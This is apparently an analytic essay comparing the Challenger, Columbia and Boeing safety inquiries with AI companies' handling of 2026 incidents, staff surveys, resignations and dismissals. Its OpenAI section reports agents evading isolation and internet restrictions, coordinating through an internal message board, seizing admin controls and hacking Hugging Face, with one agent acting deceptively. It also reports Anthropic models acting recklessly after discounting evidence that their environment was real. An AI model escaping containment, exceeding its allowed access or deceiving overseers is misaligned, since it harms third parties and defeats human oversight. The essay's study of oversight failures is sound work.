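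Sometimes an organisation does not explain why it has done less than it pledged. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements that OpenAI signed in November were narrower. The company presented them as meeting a different commitment, made under a White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI called the arrangement a first phase, so the access may still widen.

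Companies could make these judgements much easier. When they change a safety framework, they could publish the date someone first proposed the change and what the old rule would have required of the models then in training. Anthropic already publishes a log of its changes with reasons, which is more than most companies do, but the log doesn't include either.

Anyone compiling such a record will probably find broken promises more easily than kept ones. Suppose a company makes 20 commitments and keeps 16. If the press covers three of the four it broke and two of the 16 it kept, readers will think the company breaks 60% of its promises, when it breaks 20%. The two delays that Kolter described became public only because Musk sued. Few people noticed when Anthropic recorded that it had met two goals in its safety plan, including launching some ambitious security research.

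Companies' own announcements have the opposite bias, since they mention sacrifices but seldom promises the company quietly dropped. It is better to list every dated promise an organisation has made before looking up what happened to any of them, and to keep the ones with no known outcome on the list.

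## Accident and incident inquiries

A company usually chooses which of its failures to announce, but it may lose that choice after a serious accident, when investigators can collect internal emails, meeting notes and drafts. For each warning, they work out who knew about it and when, whom they told, and what they did next. If three warnings in two months all stopped at the same level, the organisation probably has a problem with escalation (passing a concern up to someone who can act on it).

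### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its report that June reconstructed a conference call from the evening before the launch.

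Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest previous launch. They expected the seals to be about 20°F colder than that in the morning. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote.

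Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected to launching Challenger, told the commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. A contractor normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but on the night before the launch, he said, "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't.

On the call the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove that cold endangered the booster seals with their charts, which concentrated on flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred on a warm day as well as on the coldest one, so temperature didn't look decisive. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones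 was about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures before the launch, but nobody on the call made the comparison.

A missing chart would usually have delayed the launch, but the rule had been reversed, so the launch could go ahead without it. The NASA executives who gave final approval never heard about the call, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

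### How damage came to seem normal

Before the Challenger accident, NASA was under pressure to launch often. It had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Despite this pressure, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the rules, though she had begun her research suspecting that they had broken them.

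Engineers first found an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed no erosion, but they measured the damage, calculated that the joint could survive more, and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this process, in which each departure from the standard becomes the baseline for judging the next, the normalisation of deviance.

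A run of safe flights made this easier, although it was weak evidence of safety. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still about 79%, so the record gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

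In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure influenced which problems seemed worth a delay and how strong an objection had to be before anyone acted on it. Competent people who cared about the crew could respond to that pressure without noticing. Her account may be a little generous, because in 1985 NASA formally made the O-ring problem a reason not to launch. The responsible manager had the authority to waive that restriction and did so for every flight after that, so it never prevented a launch.

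### Columbia's missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, found that NASA staff had made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military equipment might have been able to take. Managers cancelled the effort six days into the flight, after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures.

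The engineers assessing the damage had to show that they needed the pictures, but without them they couldn't show how bad the damage was. The board recognised the same reversal that Boisjoly had described. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. The board's investigators found the draft, which showed how worried he was in a way that the minutes of the managers' meetings couldn't have.

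Foam loss had also become ordinary. It had occurred on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a repair job between flights. The agency was working towards a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to it. Pictures might not have saved the crew, since NASA later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been feasible but very risky.

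The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". This is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she worked with the board and contributed to its chapter comparing the two accidents. The cancelled requests and the unsent email are better evidence, since they date from before anyone knew the outcome.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

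The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company whose work they approve also pays them, so they have a more direct conflict of interest than Gujarat's pollution auditors, who worked for separate firms.

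Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had encountered this kind of fault in a simulator in 2012. He took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and the rules may not have required them to.

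Congress then ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel's 24 members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised the unit that works for the FAA. The panel agreed that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but found that they could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide temporary layoffs. It also doubted that the company's reporting channels ensured open communication without retaliation.

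Boeing had plenty of written policy on safety culture, but the procedures kept changing, and many of the employees the panel interviewed couldn't explain what the policy was for or how it worked. The panel said it had not found evidence of a commitment to safety "that matched Boeing's descriptions". Reading only the policies would have given a much better impression of the company. AI companies' safety frameworks should also be checked against what employees know, for example by asking a few engineers separately who can stop a test at night.

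The review panel had done most of its work before January 2024, when the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Its members knew about the earlier crashes, but they were describing how Boeing worked at the time rather than explaining an accident. This makes their findings somewhat more useful as a model for judging organisations that have not had an accident.

### OpenAI from May to July 2026

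The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began with smaller incidents inside the company. OpenAI was testing the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got round both restrictions and used a shared internal service as a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026.

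- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that somebody had taken over its administrator controls. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
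- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 to 21 July:** Another internal alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. On 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly a day later.

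OpenAI's staff had their first sign of trouble about six weeks before the attack and a second two weeks before it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and other staff had linked it to the evaluation eight days before the response. As with the Thiokol engineers' objection, people in the organisation had the information, but it didn't reach those deciding whether to continue.

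In July, OpenAI treated the incident as an ordinary security fault. It closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Both steps were reasonable, but the models were still looking for ways out and found another within about a day. On 7 July, OpenAI needed to judge whether the fix would hold against these particular models. It has not said whether anyone considered this or, if so, who made the judgement.

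The advice of 27 June also sounds like a reversed burden of proof, since "not required" suggests that staff were looking for a reason to stop. But one phrase in a report written two months later is weak evidence. OpenAI's planned changes are more revealing. The company said it would define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and clarify who can pause an activity and who approves restarting it. It would have little need to do this if the answers had been clear in June.

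At least three explanations fit this record. Staff may have grown used to agents misbehaving, as NASA grew used to foam. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Or each team may have had only part of the information, with no routine for combining it. Or people may have understood the danger but hesitated to interrupt testing. Executives had told two worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible. The notes responders wrote on 27 June would help distinguish between these explanations. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning.

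The attack was also hard to miss by the end, but OpenAI took a week to recognise it. The July alert came from OpenAI's own tool, so Hugging Face's announcement may not have prompted it. But responders made the connection partly because Hugging Face could confirm that the stolen credentials matched. If the victim had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its models had done.

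### Who investigated the AI companies

OpenAI investigated itself, with outside advisers that included the security firm CrowdStrike. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. That committee was already overseeing the company's safety practices, so a full review would have to examine what the committee knew.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI gave them conversations with staff and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators published many embarrassing findings, including that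 about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for improvement. The May sighting, the June advice and OpenAI's discovery of the attack fell outside those dates. The decision to restart fell within them, but it was not part of the agreed subject. Almost everything outsiders know about the organisation's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

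The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion of the report (2026), one commenter argued that nobody should call an inquiry independent when the company can redact it and decline to invite the same people next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days and twice let the investigators return for more data.

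According to a footnote quoted in the same discussion, the investigators had so little time that they relied on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 models to read the records, and a version of GPT-5.6 had taken a minor part in the attack. One of the model's summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught this error and saw no sign that it was deliberate, but they couldn't have reread all the records themselves.

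Anthropic examined its own incidents too. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it described three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. (UK government testers reported a separate one.)

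Anthropic called its own product reckless, which counts in its favour on honest reporting. But that assessment is about the models, and the misconfiguration was a human error. To judge the company as the Rogers Commission judged NASA, an outsider would need to know who set up the tests, who could have checked the connection, and whether anyone had noticed it earlier. OpenAI's account of what its staff decided and when is incomplete, but it is the kind of record an outsider would need.

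### Independence, evidence and follow-up

| Inquiry | Who chose the investigators | How they got evidence | Who followed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger, 1986 | The president | Sworn testimony and NASA's records | NASA, reporting to the president |
| Columbia, 2003 | Mostly NASA, which then gave the board more independence | More than 200 formal interviews and NASA's records | A separate task group |
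| Boeing's safety culture, 2024 | The FAA, on orders from Congress | Company documents, surveys and interviews | Boeing and the FAA |
| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI provided | OpenAI, with oversight from its Foundation's committee |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Its own records | Anthropic |

An inquiry can be harsh on the organisation that set it up. NASA wrote the Columbia board's first charter and changed it after complaints that the board wasn't independent enough, and the board severely criticised NASA. More importantly, the board could examine NASA's managers, whereas METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess OpenAI's response.

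Aviation has a standing investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can issue subpoenas and does not regulate or promote the industry. Even so, it struggled to get information from Boeing after a door panel blew off one of the company's aircraft in 2024. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing still had not supplied the names of the workers who dealt with that part of the aircraft. Boeing supplied the names after the hearing, but it could find no record of who had removed the panel's bolts and believed that nobody had made one. An inquiry cannot subpoena a record that was never made, so what it can learn depends partly on how well the organisation kept records beforehand.

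Legal demands for evidence from OpenAI have come from the states. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to a press release from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), and California issued its own before suing the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". His office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

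OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). A claim about the company's culture from someone suing it is an allegation, and no court has ruled on it. The lawsuit may be more useful for the documents it could make public than for such allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that it might produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow noted that the companies' records could stay private if the case settles before trial.

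Following up on recommendations is the weakest part of inquiries in every field. The Rogers Commission called for a stronger, more independent safety organisation at NASA, but 17 years later the Columbia board found that safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they were checking. The board listed 15 changes for NASA to make before another launch, and a separate task group judged that NASA had not fully met three of them. The shuttle flew anyway in July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off. But because outsiders had the list and the task group checked it, the public could see which changes NASA had not completed. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack, which preceded its training pauses, has no comparable public checker for each item.

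The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a partial remedy. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. Its main questions are what drove the models to misbehave and how training produced it. An inquiry modelled on the NTSB's would apply the same questions to the staff.

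### Hindsight, and the accidents that didn't happen

Everyone who reads the entry for 27 June knows what happened two weeks later. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed how much such knowledge can change a judgement. They asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those who judged the case in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those who learned that the flood had come thought the city had been negligent not to. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

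A fairer judgement of the June advice would consider what the on-call staff could see and how much time each response would have taken. Suppose they had handled 200 similar alerts that year, all harmless, and each stop would have lost half a day of testing. Stopping every time would have lost 100 days, so carrying on might have been a sensible rule. (The figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.) But a note telling senior staff that agents had built a message board would have taken ten minutes. The argument that the problem is obvious only in hindsight is therefore a decent defence of not stopping, but a poor one of failing to tell the leaders who were managing the next incident.

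Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had also used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, we should expect it to catch this incident, and its success would be little evidence that it would catch the next one. An alert also doesn't stop a model by itself, and staff did get an alert in June.

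A more basic difficulty is that inquiries mostly study organisations that had accidents. Suppose 10 of 100 organisations had a serious accident, and investigators found schedule pressure in all 10. If 81 of the other 90 were under the same pressure, 11% of the organisations under pressure had accidents, compared with 10% overall, so knowing about the pressure would barely help predict accidents.

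Some researchers have instead studied organisations that do dangerous work and seldom fail. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers, and others in their group studied air traffic control and nuclear power. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the commander praised the seaman at a ceremony.

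A crew like that would likely hear about problems early. But these studies have the opposite gap, because they looked mainly at successes, and other organisations may praise people who report mistakes and still have accidents. A good record can also be due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental war. He found many alarming near misses, and the organisations involved had often failed to learn from them.

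Near misses are the best available comparison, since they show how the same people handled similar warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Airline crews have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, through a system that NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to their own regulator. OpenAI may already have the records for such a comparison. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If staff promptly escalated most of those cases but mishandled this one, the June advice was probably an isolated mistake; if they let most of them continue, it reflected how the company normally worked.

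## What staff report, from surveys to resignations

An organisation's staff can often see a problem developing long before an accident brings in investigators. Industrial companies have used questionnaires to ask staff about such problems for decades. Outsiders have mostly had to wait for someone to resign before learning about problems at AI companies.

### Safety-climate surveys

In a safety-climate survey, employees report how their workplace treats safety in practice. They usually rate statements from 1 to 5, on topics such as whether managers act quickly on a reported hazard and whether supervisors overlook the rules when work is behind schedule. Dov Zohar gave a 40-item version to workers in 20 Israeli factories for *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), and found that factories with better scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors rated more highly.

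To combine the answers, researchers average each employee's ratings, then average the employees in a team or company. The second average means little unless the employees roughly agree, so researchers often check agreement with this formula:

agreement = 1 − s²/2

Here s² is the variance of the team's ratings, and 2 is the variance we would expect if people picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random. If ten people all answer 3, agreement is 1. If five answer 1 and five answer 5, the average is still 3, but the variance is 4 and agreement is −1, which researchers treat as no agreement. The second team probably contains two groups with very different experiences, and the average doesn't reflect the experience of either group.

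When a company's safety team is small, readers can also learn almost nothing about how it treats safety research from a company-wide average, because the team's ratings barely change it. If 50 safety researchers rate their employer 2.0 on average and 5,000 other employees rate it 4.2 on average, the overall score is 4.18.

Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries, but Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's scores better than its scores predicted later injuries. Their paper, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and separated those that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Of the topics the surveys covered, managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. The longer the period over which researchers counted injuries, the weaker the surveys' predictions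 were.

If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in September 2026, a bad score would partly have reflected the attack on Hugging Face, which everyone already knew about. A score from April, before the attack, would have been more useful. But these surveys have mostly been tested against ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to count, and it is unclear how well they would predict a rare failure of an AI system.

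### Surveys of AI researchers

No representative survey of a frontier company's staff is public. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to take an anonymous survey, and has promised a report. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. These choices protect respondents, but the results won't show which company to trust. Staff who volunteer may also be more worried than their colleagues, or less afraid to speak up.

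AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblowing channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

The closest academic study mostly reached people outside the companies. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference, and interviewed 17. About 71% of the survey sample worked at universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry. The study examined why the field does so little research with human participants, so company research came up only in passing. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people trust their evidence too readily because they employ the best scientists. Others doubted that company research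 was rigorous or neutral. These comments describe the companies' reputation among outsiders, who can't see what happens to a finding inside a company.

The interviewees knew more about their own institutions. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared about benchmarks and building artificial general intelligence, planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher lost a major grant and couldn't run a $300,000 study. When participants rated obstacles from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. Universities therefore have their own problems with freedom of inquiry, though fear for one's career doesn't seem to be the main one. (Anyone whose career had suffered badly enough to leave the field would have been less likely to take the survey.)

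### Five resignations

AI researchers who resign publicly usually make claims about AI as well as about their employer. To judge the employer, an outsider needs claims about what it did. A warning that AI could kill everyone may be right, but people at both careful and careless companies can believe it, so it doesn't show which kind of company the researcher left.

Jan Leike's statement of May 2024 was mostly about his employer, OpenAI. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that much more of its effort should go into security, monitoring, preparedness and safety, according to a news report quoted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*. His most useful claim was that his team had been short of computing power, because internal records could confirm or refute it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but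 he could hardly have invented the shortage, because his whole team would have known the claim was false.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 without specifying why, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did write that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Both are claims about Anthropic, but without an example, readers can't tell whether he meant a suppressed result or the ordinary compromises of a busy job. He also warned that the world was in peril, and that warning covered much more than AI.

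Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI that same week, objected specifically to the advertisements the company had begun putting in ChatGPT, to which users had confided an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the financial incentives to lead the company to break those promises (Tech Brew, 2026). Outsiders can check this prediction by seeing whether ads start to affect answers. But making it didn't depend much on inside knowledge either, since anyone who remembered Facebook could have made the same argument.

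Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Coxon also made broad claims about AI, including that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything.

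Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "express fear privately". If so, their public statements understate what they believe. But he named nobody, and people often sound more frightened in private conversation than they would if they had to give a probability.

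David Robinson had seen more of OpenAI's safety procedures than Coxon had. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, and that he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

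OpenAI could easily answer that last claim by naming a few such people. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, instead said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. The pauses were real, so this is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it doesn't address whether staff have time to think between launches. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which is a reason to expect the essay to be polished but no reason to expect it to be false.

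### Staff who agreed and stayed

Unusually, several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon after the resignation. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that even Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

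Hubinger and Marks confirmed what Coxon had said about people's beliefs, but this does not mean they agreed that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. They may have stayed because they thought the company was doing better than its rivals, or that they could do more good inside it. Hubinger's admission was inconvenient for a company preparing to sell shares, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's senior safety staff could state an embarrassing opinion in public that September. It is weaker evidence that they could publish an embarrassing test result, since an opinion about extinction reveals no confidential data.

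Far more employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research if necessary. It had 1,171 signatures from frontier companies at one count and 1,386 at a later one, which Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed was 8–10% of their staff, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

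A petition is a poor substitute for a survey, because nobody knows how many of the other 90% disagreed, never saw it or were afraid to sign. Signatories also meant different things by signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amodei signed too and that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly. Signing was therefore probably safe for most employees, and the statement contained no complaint about any employer.

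### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 11 September, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed him, Wang and another safety researcher, Mikita Balesni.

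The dismissals followed a leak investigation, described in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Information had published a story on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, saying that the model revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni says investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

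OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what they had described, without saying how. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't approved, but using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

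The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak was on the team working with METR, and Balesni says he had removed company secrets from a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. He wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says she was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, though OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the company to remove it. She had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The company's spokeswoman then said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the case against Wang rather unclear.

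OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety researchers together, which could mean that it was punishing them for speaking out. It could also mean that they broke rules about outside contacts, since researchers who work closely with outsiders have the most opportunities to do so. Disappearing messages make it harder to tell which explanation is right, because they remove a record that could have shown whether the researchers broke the rules. The most useful documents would be OpenAI's written rules on outside contacts as they stood in August, the permission that Balesni says he received, and the investigators' findings.

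In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner has said the real reason was a security concern he took to the board. Two disputed cases justify asking OpenAI for more detail, but they do not establish a pattern of retaliation.

The dismissals could discourage honest reporting even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, cautious people will avoid the useful ones too. In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take the company little effort and would help whichever account of the dismissals is true. The researchers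 also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with them and would announce details within weeks.

### Who leaves, and who is heard

People who are unhappy with how a company handles safety are more likely to leave it, which changes what the remaining staff report. Suppose 20 of 100 safety researchers distrust their managers, and 10 of them resign. The share who distrust their managers falls from 20% to 11%, so the next staff survey looks better although nothing has improved.

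Not everyone who leaves can speak freely about their former employer. A researcher whose visa depends on finding another job soon has more to lose by speaking out than one with savings, and so does anyone who hopes to work at another frontier company. Exit agreements once kept some former OpenAI staff from speaking, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still limit what people can describe. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

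Confidentiality also affects what departing staff talk about. A researcher can say publicly that AI might cause extinction without revealing any secrets, but describing the test that worried her may break her contract. So we should expect people who resign publicly to say a lot about AI in general and little about their employer, even when the details are damning. Sharma's letter is consistent with either a serious but confidential complaint or no specific complaint.

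The press then picks the most dramatic cases, so a researcher who moves to a university because she prefers teaching probably won't make the news. paddo reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. But Leike ran the team whose computing power was in question and made a more specific complaint about his employer.

Counting departures avoids some of these problems, but only if we also know the team's size and normal turnover. After Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team normally loses 15% of its staff each year, and that eight people leave in one year. That would be far fewer than the 30 departures expected in a team of 200, but more than the four or five expected in a team of 30.

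Even in the team of 30, there is about a 7% chance of losing eight or more people in a normal year. If journalists watch 14 teams of that size, they should expect about one to lose that many by chance, and they will write about that one. It is better to compare the team with other research teams at the same company over the same months. When staff become able to sell their shares, for example, people may leave every team at once, and departures from the safety team would then be weak evidence about safety.

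### What the law protects

Whistleblower law should reduce some of this silence by making it safer to report a problem before resigning. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the main protection used to be Labor Code section 1102.5, a general statute that protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or within their company. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the statute's most important gap is that it doesn't cover serious public safety risks that break no law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

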